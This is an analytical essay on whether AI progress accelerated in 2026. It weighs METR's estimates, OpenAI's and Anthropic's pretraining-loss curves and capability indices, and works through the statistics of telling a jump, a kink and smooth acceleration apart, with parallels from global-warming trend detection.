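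Other forecasters have also relied on a lasting change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) combined METR's estimate of a doubling with its guess that AI caused 80 percent of the acceleration, and concluded that AI was speeding up progress about 1.7 times. That put the real world five months ahead of their AI 2027 scenario. Before METR's report, the most bullish of them gave a 50 percent chance that AI could replace a company's human AI researchers before 2029. Afterwards, all of them expected this in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. If Mythos was a one-off jump, METR's AECI figures give little reason for such a large change in their forecasts.

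### What outsiders can't check

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could tell readers where a redaction affected its conclusions but not what the redacted evidence was. Bot Mutiny lists the main omissions as intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic improvement, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement more than they should. METR also worked only from records and interviews and did not test the unreleased models for the assessment.

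The missing data matter for the choice of shape. dprkay points out that a chart of training compute could help explain the gap between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7. If Mythos Preview was on the compute trend and Opus 4.7 well below it, the gap would reflect Opus 4.7's lower compute, and there would be less need to assume a jump. If Mythos Preview used far more compute than the trend, a jump in level would be easier to explain. One Anthropic researcher gave METR a preferred explanation that did not involve AI assistance, but the published version omits it.

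METR also saw pretraining metrics, which can show whether a model's gain came from pretraining or from later stages. Anthropic did not let METR publish its main intermediate measures, but OpenAI released its own models' pretraining losses later that month.

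## OpenAI's pretraining loss, 2022 to 2026

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining losses of its models since GPT-3.5. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Later training, much of it by reinforcement learning, turns the resulting base model into an assistant that can solve problems. Pretraining loss measures only the first stage. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), considers this loss key to understanding how AI advances and wants developers to use it in shared safety standards.

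### How the loss works

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation. The model reads a text, and at each step the tester notes the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. For a text of N tokens:

loss = −(1/N) × sum of ln p(token | earlier tokens)

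If a model gives three tokens probabilities of 50, 25 and 80 percent, the terms are 0.69, 1.39 and 0.22, and the loss, their mean, is 0.77. The loss is also called log-perplexity, since perplexity is exp(loss). The next table uses the losses in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). Its last column is exp(−loss), the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

| Model or level | Loss | Perplexity | Average probability of the right token |
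|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| First model with groundbreaking results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
| Where OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities | 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

OpenAI tested every model on the same text, taken from its own codebase and kept out of training. Unlike the speech tests, this test never changes, and unlike the ECI, it doesn't require estimating how hard one test is compared with another. The loss also reflects small improvements, even when a model would pass the same tasks as before. It doesn't depend on how long a model may think, because written-out reasoning does not lower it.

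Losses on a fixed text can be misleading when models have learned from different data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, rejected a fixed text for their own experiments for this reason. A model trained on more code will predict code better without necessarily being more capable in general, an objection the philosopher Toby Ord raised to OpenAI's chart. Somewhat reassuringly, Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* that losses on code, web text and miscellaneous text were strongly correlated across 19 reasoning models with downloadable weights. But none of those models came from OpenAI, whose training data may have come to resemble its own codebase more closely.

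According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI may also not have corrected for the new way of dividing text into tokens that it adopted with GPT-4o. If the new method needs 5 percent fewer tokens for the same code, each token carries more information, and a model that predicts the code as well as GPT-4 has a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91. That increase would hide about two years of progress at the slow pace before 2026 and make the early record look too flat. The GPT-4o change could not explain the fall in 2026 unless the tokens changed again.

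### METR's two-segment fit

Writing for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a kink to OpenAI's data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until a break in February 2026, then by 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. METR's estimates of the speed-up range from about four to ten times depending on how it fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

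OpenAI published losses for 13 models. At least five came out before the break (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.2), so the steep segment includes at most eight, all from a nine-month period. Some of these may share a base model, in which case they add little independent evidence. METR left out one unreleased OpenAI model, which has a lower loss than GPT-6.2 Astra, the newest released model. OpenAI dated the unreleased model by when it was evaluated. Developers usually evaluate a model before they release it, so including this one could have made the fall look too steep.

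Unlike the fits to the ECI, this one includes models that did not set records. GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from February 2025, had a lower loss than GPT-5.2, which came out ten months later. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-5.2 was barely better than GPT-4, that improvement resumed with GPT-5.3, and that OpenAI did not match GPT-4.5 until GPT-5.5 in April 2026. METR's steep line falls by 0.117 between mid-February and mid-November, with 0.029 of that coming before the release of GPT-5.5. About a quarter of the steep fall therefore only returned the loss to a level that OpenAI had reached more than a year earlier.

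Ord also suspects that the shape of the whole curve is an artefact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase calls this doubtful but possible, and reports that OpenAI admits the test text is small. Because every model is tested on the same text, some of the error would cancel out when comparing models. A small text is more of a problem if newer models are especially good at the kind of code it contains.

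### The catch-up explanation

*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on LessWrong, gives a fairly ordinary explanation for the timing. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. Around March 2026 it produced a model known as Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the methods its researchers had accumulated in the meantime, and put its unused computing power into several larger training runs in quick succession. Once it has used up this backlog, the loss should fall more slowly again. gw calls this explanation "the null hypothesis to beat", without claiming that it is definitely what happened, and criticises METR for omitting it.

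*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) describes the same mechanism in a scenario where developers agree not to go below a certain loss. Researchers would keep finding better methods that nobody could fully use. A company that later broke the limit could catch up very quickly and return to roughly its original trend. OpenAI's difficulties with scaling may have acted as an unintended limit of this kind.

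At the fitted pace of 0.022 a year, two years of missed progress would lower the loss by only 0.044. Nine months of normal progress would bring the total to about 0.06, half of the 0.117 fall on METR's steep line. The catch-up explanation therefore works only if the underlying pace was faster than the fitted one and the delay held the record back before 2026. If the fall contains 2.75 years of progress, the underlying pace is 0.043 a year.

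Such a pace is plausible. GPT-5.2's loss was close to GPT-4's 0.91, so if METR's line stood at about 0.90 at the break, it would have reached 0.78 by mid-November. A straight line from GPT-4 to that point falls by 0.035 a year, and one from GPT-3.5 falls by about 0.05 a year. The backlog can therefore account for the whole fall in 2026 without any lasting change in the speed of research, though this doesn't show that it did.

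### What to expect from the next models

If the backlog explanation is right, the record contains a jump spread over several releases. The steep segment starts at T, February 2026, and ends at some later date E, when the old slope returns:

loss = a − 0.022t − 0.134·max(0, t − T) + 0.134·max(0, t − E)

Without the last term, this model is METR's kink. If E is later than the newest model, the last term is zero for every result in the record. The two curves then have the same residual sum of squares, and the kink can score better on an information criterion only because it has one fewer parameter. The data show only that E probably hasn't passed. The unreleased model's lower loss also suggests that improvement continued beyond GPT-6.2 Astra.

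Their forecasts soon separate. The next table starts from a loss of 0.78 in mid-November 2026 and assumes that any catch-up ended there.

| What happens next | Loss in November 2027 | Loss reaches 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| The kink lasts, 0.156 a year | 0.62 | May 2027 |
| Catch-up ends, underlying pace of 0.043 | 0.74 | September 2028 |
| Catch-up ends, old fitted pace of 0.022 | 0.76 | Mid-2030 |

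The kink forecasts a loss of 0.70 by May 2027, and the two versions of catch-up forecast 0.76 and 0.77. One new base model may not be enough to choose between them, because developers sometimes train a base model of unusual size. GPT-4.5's loss was about 0.03 below GPT-5.2's, which is about half the difference between the forecasts. Two new base models near 0.77 would be strong evidence that the steep stretch had ended. New versions of GPT-6.2 Astra with better reinforcement learning would not be evidence either way, since they would have the same pretraining loss.

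A further fall would be harder to interpret. gw allows for several overlapping scale-ups, so catch-up could last through another release. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks AI could help produce a burst of breakthroughs in training methods as early as 2027. If that burst arrived just as the backlog ran out, the record would show one long steep segment with two different causes.

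### Floors and computing power

A straight line can't continue indefinitely on this scale either. At 0.156 a year, the loss would reach zero before the end of 2031, which would require a model to predict every token with certainty. Real text is partly unpredictable, so the loss has a floor above zero. Larsen and colleagues note that Pachocki lists the unknown floor among the problems with using loss as a limit.

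Researchers usually describe the approach to the floor with a power law:

loss = F + A·C^(−α)

F is the floor, C is the computing power used in training, and A and α are constants. Better methods act like extra computing power, so any fall in loss from L₁ to L₂ is equivalent to multiplying C by ((L₁ − F)/(L₂ − F))^(1/α). If C grows by the same factor every year, the loss falls by less each year as it approaches the floor.

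The next table converts METR's two slopes. It again uses a loss of 0.90 at the break and starts the early segment in late 2022. The exponent α is set to 0.15 for illustration.

| Assumed floor | Yearly growth in equivalent computing power, before | After | Ratio of the logarithmic growth rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2-fold | 3.4-fold | 7.9 |
| 0.3 | 1.3-fold | 6.9-fold | 8.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.4-fold | 22-fold | 9.1 |
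| 0.6 | 1.6-fold | 81-fold | 10.0 |

Changing the scale makes the break sharper here, whereas it made AlexNet's jump on ImageNet disappear. Each further reduction in loss takes a larger multiple of computing power, so the same fall counts for more when it comes later. The ratio does not depend on α. The actual growth after the break is much less certain, ranging from 3.4-fold to 81-fold depending on the loss floor, which is unknown.

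The conversion also changes the forecast for November 2027. With a floor of 0.5 and equivalent computing power still growing 22-fold a year, the loss would be 0.68 instead of 0.62, which is still well below the catch-up forecasts.

Patel and Han trained small models with methods and public data from each year between 2019 and 2025. Over that period, better data were worth a 12-fold increase in computing power and better models a 3.7-fold increase. If the two gains multiply, they come to 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. The table's range for OpenAI before the break is lower, at 1.2-fold to 1.6-fold a year, which fits the idea that its base models had fallen behind what was possible. But with an α of 0.05, the table's range would be 1.6-fold to 3.7-fold, and most of this evidence would disappear. Gains in small experiments also may not carry over to large models.

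Raschka would like to see the same chart plotted against the computing power used in training. That would help separate the two explanations, because larger training runs alone would move OpenAI's models along the old curve, while better methods would move them below it. Even then, the chart would not show whether the better methods came from a backlog of human research or from a lasting speed-up due to AI assistance.

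### Anthropic's curve

If the break came from a delay at OpenAI, a company without that delay should show a smaller break. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan 2026). Techkoll describes METR's reading of the curve, which METR added to its November post. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026 than before, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's. METR suggests that part of the difference comes from the years before 2026, when OpenAI's loss was fairly flat and Anthropic's kept falling.

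This supports the catch-up explanation for part of OpenAI's break. It doesn't explain why Anthropic sped up, and a change at both companies could come from something they share, such as better hardware or help from AI. Comparing the sizes of the two breaks can't show which explanation is right, because the companies measured loss on different test texts, and a one-point drop on one isn't equivalent to a one-point drop on the other.

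### Why the capability indices have no break in 2026

On 5 December, three METR researchers published a note about a puzzle in OpenAI's data. According to Techkoll, neither the ECI nor the METR Capability Index (MCI), which appears in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues, has a break when the loss began to fall faster. Better base models should help with most tasks, so one would expect both indices to have accelerated too.

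The expected effect on the ECI is fairly large. Between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the loss fell by 0.08 while the ECI rose by 7.2 points, or 90 points per unit of loss. At that rate, METR's old slope corresponds to 2 ECI points a year and the new one to 14, so the frontier should have risen 12 points a year faster from February. OpenAI's scores show no such gain. They rose from 161.7 for GPT-5.5 Pro in April to 166 for GPT-6 Astra in September, about 10 points a year, compared with 14 on the earlier trend for reasoning models. The conversion rate is only a rough guide, since GPT-4 may also have improved through later training. If pretraining accounted for only half of the 7.2 points, the expected extra gain by September would be 3.5 points, not much more than the usual error in a score.

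The note's explanation is a hypothesis. Models differ in how well they turn extra output tokens into better answers, and the indices let them use many tokens. Progress in this skill can raise a model's scores while its pretraining loss hardly changes. The three researchers think that OpenAI's models have differed over time in how much they relied on lower pretraining loss and how much on better use of output tokens. METR publishes such notes as unfinished work that gets less review than its reports and does not necessarily represent the organisation's view.

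There is good evidence that ECI capability scores can rise with little change in pretraining loss. Lorica points out that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning. According to Techkoll, Kaplan also says that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised ECI scores with almost no change in loss. In Ivanov's sample, the ECI score at a fixed loss rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the pace of the best models with downloadable weights. OpenAI's loss was nearly flat in mid-to-late 2024, when nostalgebraist places the break in its ECI scores.

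This evidence explains 2024 better than 2026. If the ECI kept its old pace while pretraining improved much faster, the other sources of progress must have slowed at about the same time. At 90 points per unit of loss, an index rising 14 points a year throughout would have gained about 12 points a year from those other sources before the break and almost none afterwards. At half that rate, their contribution would have fallen from 13 points a year to 7. OpenAI could have caused such a shift by moving computing power and researchers from reinforcement learning to pretraining, but its published losses don't show how it divided them.

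## Why ten or twenty points cannot separate the shapes

OpenAI's steep segment contains at most eight models, and Epoch AI's kink is based on 17 records. In both cases, several shapes fit the past data about equally well but give different forecasts. A short calculation gives the number of results needed to tell two shapes apart, which depends heavily on which two are compared.

### From a kink to a line, and from a kink to a quadratic

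Take n results, evenly spaced over D years, each with independent noise of standard deviation σ. Let the slope rise by c points a year at the midpoint T. Measure time as u, which runs from −1 at the start of the record through 0 at the break to 1 at the end. The kink adds c·max(0, t − T) to the old trend, which is the same as

(cD/4)·u + (cD/4)·|u|

The first term is a straight line, so a line model can absorb it. The second is a V with its point at the break. The closest line to |u| is flat, at its average height of 1/2, and the mean square of what remains, |u| − 1/2, is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. Multiplying by (cD/4)² and by n gives the extra RSS that a line leaves behind, and dividing by σ² gives the gain in fit:

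gain over a line = nc²D²/(192σ²)

This is twice the difference in log-likelihood, in the same units as AIC before the penalties. (Each extra parameter also gains about a point on average by fitting noise, which the formula leaves out.)

A quadratic can bend, so it gets closer to the V. The closest one is 3/16 + (15/16)u². Compared with the flat line, it removes 5/64 of the mean square. Since 1/12 is 16/192 and 5/64 is 15/192, only 1/192 is left:

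gain over a quadratic = nc²D²/(3072σ²)

That is one sixteenth of the gain over a line. Conversely, if progress follows a quadratic, a kink at the midpoint captures fifteen sixteenths of its curvature. Vera-Valdés (2026) proves a related result in *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*. Given enough data, a standard test for a break will almost certainly report one on a trend that steepens continuously, so the reported date need not mark any event.

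### The 17 records again

Epoch AI's published figures are enough to compare its kink with a quadratic, although Epoch AI did not do so. An AIC of 43.6 with four parameters and 17 records implies a residual standard deviation (σ) of 2.85 points. The records span 3.95 years, and the slope rises by 7.1 points a year at the break. If we treat the records as evenly spaced, with the break in the middle, we get the following gains.

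| Rival to the kink | Gain with 17 records | Records needed over the same span for a gain of 8.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Line | 8.6 | 17 |
| Jump at the same date | 8.6 | 17 |
| Jump at its best-fitting date | 3.7 | 40 |
| Quadratic | 0.5 | about 270 |

A gain of 0.5 is practically no evidence. The kink and the closest quadratic differ by 1.3 points at the break and by about half a point on average, far less than the scatter of the scores. When both curves are extended two years past the end of the record, they are 14 points apart.

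A break in the middle is close to the worst case for telling a kink from a quadratic. Moving the break to a little over a quarter of the way from either end only doubles the gain, to about 1.

On the actual scores, the kink has an RSS of 138 and the quadratic 180, which gives the kink a gain of 4.5 points rather than 0.5. The early 2024 scores are low because of the pause before Claude 3 Opus. A sharp corner suits that pattern, and the search could place the corner exactly there. After the 2-point penalty for fitting the kink's date, the kink leads the quadratic by 2.5 points on AIC, and by 0.3 on AICc with the noise variance counted as a parameter.

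### A break near the end of the record

A jump and a kink at a known midpoint leave different patterns around the best-fitting line. With a kink, the results lie above the line at both ends and below it in the middle. With an upward jump, they fall below the line before the break, jump above it at the break, then fall again. The two patterns are uncorrelated, so a jump at the same date does no better than a line in the table above.

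The patterns become more alike as the break moves towards the end of the series. The next table uses 17 evenly spaced results with σ = 2.85 and a true jump of 7.3 points, the size of the best upward jump in Epoch AI's index. The kink compared with this jump starts at the last result before it.

| Results after the break | Correlation of the two patterns | Gain of the jump over a line | Gain of the jump over a kink |
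|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 5.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 8.0 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 9.1 | 2.5 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 9.2 | 3.7 |
| 8 | 0.20 | 6.9 | 6.7 |

An analyst with only two or three results after the break can be fairly sure that something changed and still have little idea what. Anthropic was in this position in April 2026, when it had one or two records after its break dates.

Time matters more than the number of results. With A years before the break, B years after it and r results a year, the gain of a kink over a line is

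(rc²/(3σ²)) × (AB/(A + B))³

Soon after a break, B is small and the gain grows roughly as the cube of B. At the index's rate of about four records a year, with two years of data before the break, the gain is 0.6 after six months, 2.6 after one year and about 9 after two years.

Ho and colleagues detected a simulated doubling within two to three months, but under easier conditions. Their simulations had about 60 models a year, and their example noise of 0.05 units is only about 1.2 index points. Their looser standard for a detection also let in many false alarms.

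### The price of a free date

A jump can partly imitate a kink, but only if it can fall at a different date from the kink. An upward jump about three quarters of the way through the record captures 57 percent of the V left by a kink at the midpoint. In Epoch AI's index, the best-fitting upward jump falls between September and December 2024, 70 to 77 percent of the way through. Capturing 57 percent of the V reduces the kink's expected gain over the jump from 8.6 points to 3.7, before counting any noise that the search for a jump date also fits.

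Searching for the date of a break also raises the amount of evidence needed to claim one. Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues (2024), in *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet*, calculated the increase for 54 yearly global temperatures. Their statistic is the change in slope divided by its standard error. If the date is known in advance, the statistic must exceed 2.007 to be significant at the 5 percent level. For an unknown date, they simulated 100,000 series without a break, took the largest value over all the allowed dates in each, and found that 5 percent of these maxima exceeded 3.108. In units of gain, which is roughly the square of this statistic, the threshold rises from 4.0 to 9.7.

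The same statistic for Epoch AI's kink is 3.2. The threshold must be higher for 17 results than for 54, because fewer results give a less certain estimate of the noise. At the same tail probability, the threshold of 3.108 for 54 results becomes about 3.6 for 17, so the kink falls slightly short when all 17 are included.

The estimated date is also too uncertain to settle what caused a change. For a kink at the midpoint, the date's standard error is about 4σ/(c√n) years, or nearly five months for the index. That implies a 90 percent interval about 15 months wide, close to the 17 months that Epoch AI found by resampling. The post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* treats the date of the fitted break in METR's time horizons as evidence against chain-of-thought reasoning as the cause, because the break came in February or March 2024, many months before o1-preview. An error of that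 size is quite possible with a short record, and a jump can pull the fitted kink earlier still. The post's other argument, that several models without such reasoning are already on the faster trend, does not depend on the date.

Analysts also repeat their tests whenever a new result arrives. Vera-Valdés tested for faster warming in 432 overlapping windows, each one month longer than the last. Three temperature series showed significant acceleration from 2016 or 2017 without a correction for the repeated tests, but not until 2023 or 2024 with one. People who refit an AI trend after every major release face the same problem, and few correct for it.

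### Fewer independent results than points

So far we have assumed that the errors in the results are independent. In a frontier record, neighbouring results share some of their error. If neighbouring errors have correlation ρ, n results estimate a slowly changing trend only about as precisely as n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent ones.

The distances of the 17 index scores from the fitted kink have a correlation of 0.23 between one score and the next. The scores therefore carry as much information as 10.6 independent results, which reduces the gain over a line from 8.6 to 5.4. With so few scores, the correlation has a standard error of about 0.24, so its true value could be zero or 0.5. At 0.5, the scores carry as much information as fewer than six independent results, and the gain is 2.9. *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (2026) estimates a correlation of about 0.53 for global temperatures.

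AI records probably contain shared errors. Epoch AI fits all its index scores jointly, so a misjudged benchmark shifts the score of every model tested on it. Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o have confidence intervals about 13 points wide, yet all three lie between 1.9 and 2.5 points below the fitted kink. Independent errors that large would probably have scattered them more.

METR's record for 2025 had a similar weakness. According to *How to game the METR plot*, frontier models had horizons of between one and four hours that year, a range that contained only 14 tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes, although it completed about 60 percent of the tasks that take one to two hours. It failed all six tasks that take two to four hours, most of which were cybersecurity exercises. A model trained on such exercises would have a much longer horizon, and so would its successors.

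In the comments, a METR researcher replied that the exponential trend does not depend on the logistic curve, since other curves fitted to the same results also produce it. Another commenter dropped the logistic assumption and estimated success only from tasks of similar length. This gave a similar overall trend but wider intervals. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 already ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

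Keeping only record-setters also distorts the history. A model is more likely to set a record if its error happens to be positive, and the next model then has to beat that inflated score. If ten equally good models compete instead of two, the best score is on average about one standard error higher, or roughly 1.5 index points for recent models. A field that becomes more crowded can therefore seem to speed up slightly without any model being better. Ceilings have the opposite effect, flattening the end of the record.

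### What would help, and by how much

Waiting is the most effective remedy. The next table extends the idealised index record past the break, assuming that the number of records a year stays the same and the new slope lasts.

| Extra years after the break | Records | Gain over a line | Gain over a quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 8.6 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 21 | 15 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 26 | 21 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 34 | 29 | 8.8 |

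Adding four more years with 17 more records helps rule out the quadratic as much as adding about 250 results within the original span, because a quadratic cannot fit a longer straight stretch. But the slope has to stay constant for those four years. If it changes again, the analyst needs a model with two breaks and has to wait for more data.

Using all models instead of only record-setters adds data but probably also scatter. Epoch AI's analysis covered 149 models. Information is proportional to n/σ², where n is the number of models and σ is their scatter, so 149 models carry more information than 17 records only if their scatter is less than three times as large, or below about 8.4 points. The raw scores are probably more scattered than that. In March 2023 alone, GPT-4 scored 126 and Cerebras-GPT-13B scored 73. An analyst would have to account for size or compare each developer's main models,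 as Epoch AI did in one version of its 2026 study. Smaller models may also not speed up when the frontier does. In Ho and colleagues' simulations, detection was 27 percent faster when all models accelerated than when only a quarter did.

Fitting several benchmarks jointly reduces the noise. Ho and colleagues tested how well capability scores predict the logarithm of METR's time horizons. Their joint score explained 85 percent of the variation, compared with a median of 62 percent for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. The unexplained variation is therefore about 2.5 times smaller, which helps roughly as much as having 2.5 times as many results. However, the index already includes this improvement, and averaging more benchmarks does not remove real unevenness between releases.

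Training compute could account for some of that unevenness. Ho and colleagues estimate from three families of Llama models that capability rises by about 0.17 units for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of training compute. A model trained with twice the usual compute would then score about 2.8 index points above the trend, or about one standard deviation of the noise. Correcting for compute could make the record much smoother, but developers rarely publish how much they used, and the estimates for the three families range from 0.12 to 0.20.

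Fixing the date in advance lowers Beaulieu and colleagues' threshold from 3.108 to 2.007, which helps as much as having 2.4 times as many results. It also restores the full distance between a jump and a kink. It helps little in telling a kink from a quadratic, because a quadratic has no date to fix. These gains are valid only if the date comes from something other than the scores.

### The same argument about global warming

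Climate researchers have fitted these shapes to much longer series. Beaulieu and colleagues fitted both connected segments (kinks) and segments that could also change level to four records of yearly global temperature, three from 1850 to 2023 and one from 1880. In all four records, warming sped up from the 1960s or 1970s, but the date depended on the shape. The kinks fell between 1967 and 1973, and the breaks with a change of level all fell in 1963.

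Neither shape showed a further acceleration. In the British HadCRUT record, the most likely later break was in 2012, when the warming rate rose by 53 percent, from 0.019 to 0.029 °C a year. With only 11 years after the break, the slope statistic was 1.53. The formula for an off-centre kink gives the same value for its square, 2.3. The increase would have had to be 107 percent to be significant in 2023. For a change that began in 2010, the required increase falls from 84 percent in 2024 to 58 percent in 2030 and 39 percent in 2040.

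Ignoring the correlation between years gives a different answer. When Beaulieu and colleagues treated the errors as independent and allowed changes of level, the HadCRUT record seemed to have breaks in the 1970s, in 2000 and in 2012. They present this fit as an example of a mistake, because its residuals were strongly correlated.

Two years later, Foster and Rahmstorf reported with more than 98 percent confidence that warming had accelerated. Carbon Brief's *Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, study says* reports that they used the same statistical method as Beaulieu but first removed natural variation. They also had data from 2024, a very warm year. Vera-Valdés found that both the extra data and the corrections matter. Three of five temperature series corrected for El Niño and the sun showed acceleration after allowing for repeated tests, while no uncorrected series did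 in any window. Live Science's *The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014* reports that Robert Lund, one of Beaulieu's co-authors, remained less sure of an acceleration.

The shape of global warming's acceleration is still uncertain even with 672 monthly temperatures. *The kinematics of global warming* (2026) places a kink close to 2014, after requiring at least 60 months of data on each side. At its current rate, Epoch AI's frontier would take 14 years to produce 60 records. Vera-Valdés compared a quadratic with a curve whose acceleration fades over time. With the straight-line part removed, the two curves have a correlation of 0.97. The quadratic fits better by 8 to 22 BIC points, but the uncertainty bands of the two projections overlap through 2050. For that year, the quadratic gives 2.18 to 2.38 °C of warming and the other curve gives 1.96 to 2.16 °C.

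A long record can still settle some questions. Shi (2021), in *Changepoint Detection*, analysed the central England temperature series, one of the longest available, and preferred a model with both a jump and a kink in the late 1980s. The other break models that Shi tried also had a break at that time, with faster warming afterwards.

### Averaging the forecasts

A forecaster who can't identify the shape can still weight the candidate shapes by how well they fit. If a shape's AICc is Δ points above the best shape's, its weight is exp(−Δ/2) divided by the sum of exp(−Δ/2) over all the candidate shapes. The next table gives these weights for the 17 index records, using Nakajima and Ninomiya's 6-point penalty for the date of the jump.

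| Shape | AICc | Weight | Forecast for the start of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kink | 51.1 | 42% | 187 |
| Quadratic | 51.4 | 35% | 194 |
| Line | 52.6 | 19% | 174 |
| Upward jump | 56.1 | 3% | 170 |

The weighted average is 186. The table leaves out the downward jump, which stands for a pause, but its forecast of 188 would hardly change the result. For the uncertainty, the forecaster adds two parts:

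variance = sum of weight × (the shape's own variance + (its forecast − the average)²)

The second part alone gives a standard deviation of 8 points, about half a year of progress at the recent pace. An interval based only on the kink would leave that out.

The weights depend on which candidates the forecaster includes. Adding two more accelerating curves that fit as well as the quadratic and have the same number of parameters would raise the total weight on smooth acceleration from 35 to 62 percent without any new evidence. Vera-Valdés's two curves show how similar such candidates can be. One solution is to divide the prior weight first among broad families, such as steady progress, a break and smooth acceleration, and then among the curves within each family.

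New records change the weights, but they separate some shapes much sooner than others. The April and June 2026 records were about six points above this line's forecasts, but within a point of the kink and quadratic forecasts.
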